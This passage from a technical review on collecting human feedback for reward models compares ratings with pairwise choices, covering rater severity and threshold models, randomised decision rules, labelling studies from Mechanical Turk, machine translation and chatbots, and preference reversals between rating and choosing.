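To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose the strict and lenient raters each rate many responses, and the latent scores in both sets follow a standard normal distribution. Ignoring noise, the strict rater's ratings have a mean of 1.80 and a standard deviation of 0.99, while the lenient rater's have a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 1.15. Standardising turns A's 3 into 1.21 and B's 5 into 1.16, so A is again slightly ahead. If the latent scores in the strict rater's set had been half a unit higher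 on average, A's standardised score would have fallen to 0.59 and B would have been ahead again, because standardising lowers a response's score when the rater's other responses are better.

Standardising can also remove real information. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* found that people with higher emotional intelligence chose extreme answers more often, because they recognised which options were clearly right or wrong. If skilled raters of AI responses behave the same way, dividing by each rater's spread will shrink the judgements of the people who see differences most clearly. Practical experience is mixed at best. John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, said his team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". The next section covers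 the evidence on whether standardising makes raters of AI output agree more.

A more flexible correction gives each rater her own thresholds and estimates them together with the scores. With five categories, each rater has four thresholds to estimate, which takes a lot of ratings. A simpler version needs fewer ratings because it uses the same threshold spacing for every rater and gives each one a single number for severity. That would suit the two raters here, since the strict rater's thresholds are 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.6 above the lenient rater's, which is close to a constant shift.

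Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a model of this cheaper kind, the many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each question, it is

log [P(rating = k) / P(rating = k − 1)] = u − a − τ_k

where a is the rater's severity and τ_k the threshold between k − 1 and k. They applied it to ratings of hate speech, where a higher score means a more hateful comment. Nine language models differed systematically from human raters in severity, so pooling the models' ratings with human ones would have mixed different scales.

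Because this model compares neighbouring categories, its thresholds can come out in the wrong order, a sign that some middle category is never the most likely answer. For the question about violence, the language models' thresholds were badly out of order, even though their ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1, was 0.758). Raters who all skip the same categories still agree, so high agreement does not prove that a rating scale works as intended.

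Threshold models need raters to rate some of the same responses, or at least to be assigned responses at random. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, we can't tell from the ratings whether B scored higher because its rater was lenient or because it is a better response. Even if we knew the thresholds exactly, A's 3 would place it between 0.8 and 1.5 and B's 5 would place it somewhere above 0.4, so either could be better. Correcting for the thresholds prevents a false conclusion here, but it doesn't show which response is better. Psychologists call a difference in thresholds between groups of people a failure of scalar invariance, and a later section describes tests for it.

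One can also keep only the order in which each rater placed her responses. This works for any distortion of the scale that preserves the order, and it doesn't require estimating anyone's thresholds. But it discards the information about absolute quality that was the main reason to collect ratings, and it gets nothing from a rater who has seen only one response. It also doesn't recover differences within a category. The lenient rater gave both A and B a 5, so her ratings yield a tie, although she might well have picked A if asked to choose.

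### When scores beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that ratings contain usable information beyond the rankings, even when nothing is known about how raters distort their scales.

In one setup, two reviewers each score one of two items, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Both reviewers would give the better item a higher score than the worse one, but their scales are otherwise arbitrary and may be chosen by an adversary. Each reviewer sees only one item, so neither can rank the two, and a method based on rankings can only guess which is better.

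Picking the item with the higher score is not guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items whose true quality lies between 0 and 1. One reports the quality exactly, and the other adds 1. The second reviewer's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. No other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing either, because it must sometimes pick the item with the lower score, and two reviewers who use the same scale could give exactly the scores for which it does so.

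Wang and Shah's solution is to randomise the decision. If the scores differ by d, their rule picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where w rises with d from 0 towards 1, as d / (1 + d) does. A tiny gap leads to something close to a coin toss, and a wide gap makes the rule trust the scores almost completely.

To see why this works, call the better item A, the other B, and the two reviewers' scales f and g. Each reviewer would score A above B, so f(A) + g(A) > f(B) + g(B). Rearranging gives

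f(A) − g(B) > f(B) − g(A)

The left side is A's lead if the first reviewer gets A, and the right side is B's lead if the first reviewer gets B. So if B scores higher under one assignment because of the reviewers' scales, A must lead by more under the other. Both assignments are equally likely, and the rule gives more weight to wide gaps than to narrow ones, so it is right more than half the time.

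For example, with the strict and lenient raters as first assigned, B leads by 2, and the rule with w(d) = d / (1 + d) correctly picks A with probability 1/6. When the raters swap responses, A leads by 3, and the rule picks A with probability 7/8. The average of the two probabilities is 52%.

That advantage is small, but it is guaranteed without any knowledge of the raters. Wang and Shah extend the result to larger groups by pairing reviewers, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote. They also use the rule to rank many items when each reviewer scores two. Their method follows the reviewers' rankings wherever these determine the order, and uses scores only for some neighbouring items whose order is still undetermined. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the method recovers the true one more often than any method that uses rankings alone.

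When raters are well calibrated, the rule with this guarantee is less accurate than picking the higher score. In one simulation where both reviewers reported true quality, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while picking the higher score would have been right every time. When one reviewer added 1 to the true quality, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and picking the higher score would have been no better than guessing. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to settings such as peer review, where people take time over their scores. They note that in quick online tasks, scores may not even match the rankings that the same people would give.

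For reward models, the result matters mainly in principle. Keeping only the order of the scores does discard usable information, but an advantage of a few percentage points rarely justifies a rule that ignores the scores almost half the time. The proof also requires each reviewer's score to rise with every improvement in quality, however slight, which no five-point scale allows. The example worked only because the strict rater has a threshold between A and B. With two lenient raters, both responses would always get a 5, and the rule would choose between them at random.

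### The cost of unknown thresholds

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, ask how many raters it takes to rank n items when each rating is coarse. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. Each rater has one hidden threshold and gives an item a 1 if its score is above the threshold and a 0 if not, so she can put two items in order only if her threshold falls between their scores. The first rater splits the items into two groups, and each later rater either splits one of the existing groups or adds nothing.

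When scores and thresholds are random, the expected number of raters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, even for a few items. Two scores can be so close that a threshold almost never falls between them, and these rare cases make the average infinite.

Villemaud and colleagues ask how many raters are needed for a nearly complete ranking. They take the two most different orders consistent with the ratings and add up how many places each item moves between them. With many more raters than items, and thresholds distributed like the scores, this total is about 2n²/m for n items and m raters. For 100 items, the total is about 20 places with 1,000 raters and about 2 with 10,000. Sorting the same items by error-free pairwise choices takes on the order of n log n choices, or several hundred for 100 items.

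Adding categories reduces the number of raters needed, but only in proportion to the number of thresholds. If the four thresholds on a five-point scale are independent, each rater is equivalent to four raters with one threshold each, so 2,500 raters could replace the 10,000. The formula also includes a penalty that grows when many items lie where few raters have thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 but the scores crowd towards the top, with density 4x³ and an average of 0.8, the same accuracy takes about 2.3 times as many raters.

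Scoring responses in a real labelling project is easier than in this model in one way and harder in another. The model's raters leave after one session, so many of the ratings are used to work out each new rater's threshold. With contractors who rate thousands of responses, this takes a much smaller share of the ratings. But a small team has few thresholds. Forty people using a five-point scale have at most 160 between them, four each, so without noise they could never sort responses into more than 161 groups, however many ratings they gave. Noise relaxes this limit for the same reason it makes Thurstone's method work. A response just below a threshold will sometimes get the higher rating, and repeated ratings show how often.

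The comparison with pairwise choices is also idealised, because real raters choose almost at random when two responses are very close in quality. Villemaud and colleagues maintain that ratings are still harder to use than noisy choices, but they support this with proofs and simulations in which every rater agrees on the order of the responses. Their result supports using choices to separate responses of similar quality. It gives no reason to abandon ratings when a developer needs to know whether a response is acceptable.

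## Speed, error and agreement when people rate and when they compare

The comparison at the end of the last section counted answers and assumed no mistakes. A developer with a fixed budget also needs to know how long each kind of answer takes and how often it is wrong. If choices are quick and reliable, many of them can make up for how little information each one contains. The two best-known experiments on this question, from 2014 and 2018, predate today's language models and did not use chatbot responses.

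### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to answer with numbers or with pairwise choices. In the age task, for example, one group estimated the ages of ten people from their photographs, while the other saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

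To compare the formats, the researchers converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had true answers. The other two asked workers to judge taglines for a product and the relevance of images to a search for "Internet". These had no true answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another.

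*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports the results again, with different figures for several tasks. Each cell below has the result for choices first, then numbers.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
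| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |

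The most striking result in the 2014 paper, on city distances, nearly disappears in the 2015 version. The 2015 table gives 144 seconds for estimating distances, the same figure the 2014 table gives for choices about spelling, so some entries may be in the wrong cells. The 2015 error rate of 20% is also hard to believe. Both papers report that combining five workers' estimates put the distances in an order almost unrelated to the true one, which fits an error rate of 46% much better. It seems safest to draw no conclusions from this task.

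Choices still have a clear advantage for circles and piano notes. For ages and spelling, the gap is 2 to 6 percentage points. The two tasks most like judging a chatbot's response also show small gaps. For taglines, choices are 2 points ahead in the first version and 2 points behind in the second. Some of the disagreement in these two tasks must come from differences in taste, which no format can remove, so a real difference in the number of mistakes could be hard to see. The experiment gives good evidence that people compare areas better than they estimate them, but very little evidence about preferences.

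### Time per task and time per answer

Workers finished the choice version sooner in all seven tasks, but the times are for whole tasks, and neither paper states how many pairs each worker saw. Both versions used the same questions, but the choice version presented them "in pairs", so workers may have given half as many answers.

The time per choice in the age task depends on how the ten photographs were paired. If they made five separate pairs, each choice would have taken 6.2 seconds, slightly less than the 7.0 seconds for an age estimate. If workers instead compared each photograph with the next one, they would have made nine choices at 3.4 seconds each, about half the time of an estimate. The researchers mention that the comparison graph for this task was disconnected, which is consistent with five separate pairs but not with nine choices between neighbours.

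If all seven tasks used separate pairs, a choice took longer than a numeric answer in three of them by the 2014 times and in five by the 2015 times. This would make sense, because a worker has to look at two items for each choice. The experiment therefore shows that people get through a set of items faster when they compare them, but not that making one choice is quicker than giving one number. Five choices between ten photographs are also far too few to rank all ten.

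### Why numbers can lose to choices

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to imply that choices can never lead to better estimates than ratings. It states that processing data cannot add information about the quantity of interest. Anyone who has ratings for two items can work out which is larger, but nobody can recover the ratings from a choice.

This would follow if people chose by giving each item a number and reporting which number was larger. Shah and colleagues take their results as evidence that people don't choose this way. Someone who cannot tell whether a circle fills 30% or 40% of its box may still see at once that it is larger than the circle beside it. Her choice is then a separate measurement with its own noise, and the inequality does not determine which of two separate measurements is better.

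That removes the objection to choices, but it isn't a reason to prefer them. The researchers' test discarded the size of every difference before counting errors, so it measured only how well each format orders two items. A rating can still be more useful than a less noisy choice because it also records how far apart the items are.

### How much less noise choices need

To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues assume that each of d items has a true quality. A numeric answer equals that quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. A choice follows Thurstone's Case V, with noise of standard deviation σ_o in the difference between the two items. They then compare the minimax errors, where the minimax error is the lowest expected squared error that any estimation method can guarantee for all true qualities the assumptions allow.

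With n numeric answers spread evenly over the items, each item gets n/d of them, and the error per item is

dσ_c² / n

With n choices spread evenly over all pairs, and n large, they prove that the error per item lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)] and B is the furthest that any true quality may lie from the average.

All three expressions contain d/n, the number of items divided by the number of answers. In either format, doubling the number of answers halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. According to Shah and colleagues, the better format therefore depends on the noise in each answer and the range of quality, not on how many items or answers there are.

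The bounds are too loose to locate the boundary between cases where choices do better and cases where numeric answers do. κ is never more than 1/4, so the upper bound is always at least 400,000 times the lower one. When B equals σ_o, it is more than 500 million times the lower one. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees an advantage for choices only if numeric answers are about nine times as noisy as choices, and an advantage for numeric answers only if they have less than about a seventieth of the noise of choices. Every realistic case falls in between. Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

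Under a standard large-sample approximation, a choice between two items carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a direct measurement of their difference in quality with the same noise. This assumes that the items are close in quality and that all raters use the same scale. The natural benchmark for the noise in a choice is the noise in the difference between two ratings, which is √2 times the noise in a single rating.

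With only two responses and equal numbers of choices and ratings, choices give the better estimate of the difference as long as their noise is no more than 13% above this benchmark. With many responses, their noise must be at least 20% below the benchmark, because each rating of a response helps to compare it with all the others, while a choice concerns only one pair. If a choice takes as long as two ratings, its noise must be 20% below the benchmark even with only two responses.

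Shah and colleagues also compared estimates for three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated the true values from their answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For spelling, the squared error was nearly equal, at 0.358 with choices and 0.350 with numbers. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with choices and 0.508 with numbers. Choices recovered the order better in both tasks. Kendall's tau, which here measures rank correlation with the truth, was 0.28 with choices and 0.13 with numbers for spelling, and 0.51 and 0.30 for piano notes. Choices might therefore suit a developer who only wants the best response, but not one who needs the distances between responses.

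They advise running a small pilot in both formats, using questions with known answers, and measuring the noise. Preferences have no known answers, but a developer can ask a rater the same question twice and see whether the answer changes.

### Ratings and choices of 800 translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both ratings and pairwise choices for machine translations of German talks into English. Two translation models produced 400 pairs of translations. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared them in pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. Participants saw a quarter of the items twice. The researchers chose pairs that were similar in length but differed in quality according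 to an automatic measure, which should have made the choices easier than usual.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance level.

| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Between raters, most consistent raters only | | 0.506 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.391 (5 of 14 raters) |
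| Between raters, most disputed items removed | | 0.324 | 0.352 |

Raw ratings and choices produced almost the same agreement between raters. Standardising, which has no equivalent for choices, raised agreement on ratings from 0.231 to 0.282. This was the only statistically significant difference among raw ratings, standardised ratings and choices. So at least some of the disagreement in the raw ratings came from differences in how the students used the scale.

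Raters agreed with their own earlier answers more often when they compared translations than when they rated them, but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a scale where 10 means very easy, against 4.8 for rating. When rating, they mainly had trouble deciding how to weigh different kinds of error, for instance in a long sentence with one serious mistake. When comparing, they mainly had trouble telling apart two translations that were similar or equally bad.

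When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the raters who were most consistent with themselves, ratings were well ahead. When they instead removed the translations that people disagreed about most, keeping at least 70% of them, choices were slightly ahead. They suggest that the main problem with ratings was inconsistent raters, while the main problem with choices was ambiguous pairs.

Two of the three researchers later drew a stronger conclusion. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) state that the common belief that comparing is easier than rating turned out to be false for machine translation, citing the alphas of 0.51 and 0.39. But those figures come from eight raters in one format and five in the other, selected using different cut-offs. The full data support only the weaker claim that neither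 format was clearly more reliable.

### Which labels trained better models

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler also trained a reward model on each kind of label. For ratings, they standardised and averaged the scores and minimised the squared error. For choices, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model. They then tested how well each model ranked 1,314 new translations by quality, measured by the number of edits needed to turn each one into a human translation. The rank correlation, in absolute value, was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on choices. Keeping only the consistent raters raised the first figure to 0.23 and lowered the second to 0.126.

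The researchers partly credit the reliability of the ratings for the advantage of squared-error training, but their control experiment suggests another cause. They trained the same two kinds of model on simulated labels, computed automatically by comparing each translation with a human one. Squared-error training won by even more, with 0.26 against 0.13, although neither format involved human raters.

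The test may be part of the explanation, because it ranked translations of many different sentences together. As an earlier section explained, choices between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts, while ratings do. The researchers suspect that the models, especially the one trained on choices, overfitted the small dataset. They had tried to prevent this by mixing in 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, about 80% of the training examples.

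The last step was to use the reward models to improve the translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the model trained on choices. The advantage for ratings was statistically significant but only 0.3 points on an automatic measure, and no person judged the final translations. A few hundred rated translations were evidently enough to improve a system in 2018. That is weak evidence about today's larger reward models, which start from language models that already represent much of what makes a text good.

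### Later studies of language-model output

The largest comparison on responses from language models is *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which collected 90,000 human judgements of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers used a smartphone app either to compare two answers, with a tie allowed, or to judge a single answer on its language, how well it did the task, and whether it contained invented content. Three people judged each item. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.54 for choices and 0.49 for single judgements.

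The difference is small, and kappa also depends on the number of categories and on which items people see. Every model was compared with every other, so many pairs must have matched a strong answer with a weak one, which makes choosing easy. The workers mostly preferred choosing, which they found easier and quicker, partly because judging a single answer required them to search online to check for invented facts. A plain 1-to-5 rating of overall quality would not require that search, though a careful comparison might.

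Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators work in three formats. In the first, a translator marked every error in a single translation with its type and severity, and a formula converted these marks into a score. In the second, she marked errors the same way in two translations shown side by side. In the third, she only said which of the two was better, and whether it was much better. The systems included GPT-4, and the researchers chose pairs of systems that were close in quality. The table shows alpha for which translation was better, or whether they tied.

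| | Errors marked, one translation at a time | Errors marked, two side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Choices again do only slightly better than single judgements, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gain for expert translators is not significant. They estimate that choices cost about a third less than marking every error. But marking every error is much more work than giving a rating, so choices would probably save less if they replaced ordinary ratings. Choices also produced more ties, 19% and 16% in the two language pairs, against 7% in both when translators marked errors one translation at a time.

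Agreement was highest when translators judged each translation separately but had both in view (middle column). When the same error occurred in both translations, they also marked it the same way more often than when they saw one translation at a time, 67% of the time rather than 24% for Chinese and 78% rather than 40% for German. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparing comes from seeing two texts together, whatever question the rater then answers. If so, ratings can share that benefit, as they may have in HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters saw both responses. However, the single-translation data dated from 2023 and the rest from 2024, so the translators' extra year of practice may explain some of the difference.

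Other recent studies are hard to use for this comparison because most report only one format or measure the two differently. *Frankentext* (2025), a paper on machine-written stories, had people judge 30 single stories and 20 pairs, but it reports raw agreement for the single stories and alpha for the pairs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 responses, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, far above the other results here. Correlations are higher when responses range from useless to excellent, but a figure this high should be replicated before anyone relies on it as evidence for ratings.

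Evidence about choices alone shows that their reliability depends on the pair. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases when they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Thurstone's model predicts a gap in this direction, but with only 75 comparisons, chance could account for it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people often contradicted themselves when comparing complex, high-quality responses, sometimes preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *PARIKSHA*, by contrast, the human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases when the two answers swapped places. A later section covers retest results for ratings from PRISM, a large dataset of people's conversations with chatbots.

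As responses get longer, reading accounts for more of the cost of labeling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses a price of $0.0022 per token (a word or part of one) and a reading speed of 260 tokens a minute. At those rates, two 400-token responses cost $1.76 and take about three minutes, whether the rater makes one choice or gives two ratings. Choosing can save only the time spent deciding on the numbers, which was most of the work when people guessed ages from photographs but is a small part of it when they read two long answers.

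## When ratings and choices point to different winners

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another and then put a higher value on the one they turned down, which is called a *preference reversal*. Choices and ratings can therefore put the same responses in different orders. A developer who picks one format because it is quick or reliable assumes that the other would have given the same order.

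### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar expected winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

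Random mistakes can't explain these reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p and sometimes gives the wrong answer in either task. Whatever the two error rates are, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the observed answers, and it can never exceed 0.25. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments, the calculation gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits. The closest fit is p = 0.5, which would make reversals in the two directions equally common. But in the first experiment, students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

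Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. Students who chose the safe bet reported about equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them (3.10 and 3.06 on a four-point scale). In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among Las Vegas casino patrons too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

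Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had almost no effect on their choices (−0.03). Choices depended instead on which bet could lose more.

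However, findings about prices may not apply to ratings. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier research, ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that attractiveness ratings and buying prices put gambles in different orders. So the gambling experiments show that changing the question can change the order, but they don't show that a 1-to-7 rating and a pairwise choice will conflict.

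### How the question can change the weights

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) offers a more general account, in which the weight people give each attribute depends on the task. It compares choice with *matching*, where a person fills in a missing value, such as a price, to make two options equally attractive. People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that the attribute's weight in ratings falls between its weights in choice and matching. If that carries over to chatbot responses, whatever raters consider most important should count somewhat more in choices than in ratings.

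Suppose someone asks a chatbot who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Response A says that it was Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation. Response B also names Curie and adds that she was born in Warsaw, worked with her husband Pierre, discovered polonium and radium, and won a second prize in 1911. But it dates the first prize to 1905. Give A 10 points for accuracy and 3 for detail, and B 6 for accuracy and 9 for detail. If a rater gives accuracy a weight of w, the overall value of a response is

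w × accuracy + (1 − w) × detail

and A comes out ahead whenever w is above 0.6.

| Weight on accuracy | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, when choosing | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5, when rating | 6.5 | 7.5 |

This rater sees the same accuracy and detail both times, but she chooses A and rates B higher. The size of the shift is invented, and a smaller one would produce different winners only if the two responses were nearly equal. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. Mellers and colleagues found that their data did not fit contingent weighting, and proposed that people combine the information by a different process when the question changes.

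### Judging alone and judging side by side

A rating also often differs from a choice in that the rater sees only one response. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his view of the long shot changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested this by changing what people saw while keeping the answer scale the same. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for one or both of two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one offered more for the smaller, undamaged one. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. An attribute that is hard to judge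 alone affects people's judgments more when they can compare options.

If so, telling people what a good value looks like should remove the reversal. In another experiment, Hsee described two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one, those shown the player that held more discs offered more. Hsee then told another group that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on most models. With that information, students offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both. A review by Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) covers many other reversals of this kind.

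Seeing the two Curie responses side by side can reverse a rater's preference in either direction, depending on what she knows. A rater who doesn't know when Curie won may miss the mistake when she reads B alone, and rate it highly for being thorough. When she sees both responses, she notices that the dates conflict, checks them, and chooses A. A rater who knows the date marks B down when she reads it alone, and finds nothing wrong with A. When she sees them together, she notices how little A tells her and may choose B.

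Extra detail can also lower a rating even when it is correct. According to Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, people average the items of information when they judge one option alone but add them when they compare two. Suppose one response makes two points worth 9 each, and another makes the same two points plus two more worth 4 each. The shorter response gets the higher rating because its average is 9 rather than 6.5, but the longer one wins the comparison because its total is 26 rather than 18. Hsee (1998) found something similar with dinnerware. People who saw one set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but they preferred the larger set when they saw both.

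Single ratings and side-by-side choices differ in both the answer scale and what the rater sees, so comparing them doesn't show which difference causes a conflict. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that when people judged gambles separately, choosing and pricing favoured the same kind of gamble. At least part of the classic reversal between choices and prices may therefore come from whether people see the gambles separately or together.

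### Five hundred pairs of chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in labels for language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then rated 24,600 of the responses singly from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the model's choice changed.

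For the human half of the study, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 500 of these pairs. Four people rated each response, and four compared each pair, with ties allowed. To compare the formats, the researchers combined three people's labels in each format and turned the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of results.

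| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time, for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo alike. That is correct by their definition, which counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement, but it suggests a much sharper conflict than the table shows. About three-quarters of the disagreements were of this kind. The two formats gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

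Many of the ties come from the procedure. Raters gave about 80% of the responses more than 4 points out of 7, and many a perfect 7, which leaves little room to separate two good responses. The researchers also appear to have rounded the average of the three ratings to a whole number, which would turn averages of 4.7 and 5.3 into a tie. The people who compared pairs saw a tie option labeled "Use Sparingly". Ratings produced ties for 40.8% of pairs and choices for 30.9%, a difference one would expect from these instructions even if everyone had the same preferences.

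Still, the agreement is weak. The two formats match for 40.6% of pairs, and they would match for about 33% by chance, given their overall shares of ties and wins. Cohen's kappa is 0.11.

The ratings and choices also came from different people, thirteen for each format, so nobody contradicted themselves, and some of the conflict must come from differences between the two groups. Bansal and colleagues provide a rough benchmark for these differences. They measured how well one person's choices matched the majority of three others, giving a full point for the same answer and half a point when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% for ratings and choices in the table above under the same rule. Changing the format thus seems to have reduced agreement no more than changing the person did. The benchmark is a little too easy to match, though, because it compares one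 person with three, while the table compares three with three and should contain less noise.

Differences between raters can't fully explain the mismatch, because when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the choices, they agreed for only 42% of 42,000 pairs. But ties account for even more of its disagreements, and its ratings and choices pointed to opposite winners for only 8.9% of pairs.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which the rater saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. The results differed from those of the single ratings for 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. Seeing the responses together may matter more than the scale, or single ratings of these responses may be so noisy that any second measurement would give different results. One person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, while the two responses in a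 pair typically differed by only 1.3 to 1.6 points even when one was rated higher. A second round of single ratings would have shown how much disagreement to expect without changing the format.

When ratings and choices produced different winners, the two responses' ratings were also closer, differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the winners matched. In the gambling experiments, by contrast, people reversed strong preferences as readily as others stuck to them.

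The researchers asked some raters to explain their answers, and report that people rate dense responses higher but prefer accuracy when they choose. Two of their printed examples show the opposite. In one, all three people who compared two descriptions of the game Age of Empires chose the more detailed one. Those who rated the descriptions gave that one the lower average score, partly because it copied its source text and broke off mid-sentence. This fits Weaver and Garcia's account, but a few examples can't establish whether ratings or choices favor detail more.

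### Does the format change the trained model?

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, by minimising squared error, and another on its choices, with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People compared these picks, and ordinary Alpaca responses, with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people made choices, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2% and the choice-trained model's picks 45.1%. The table shows the gains over ordinary Alpaca in percentage points.

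| | Reward model trained on choices | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People judge by choices | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| People judge by ratings | 4.3 | 5.0 |

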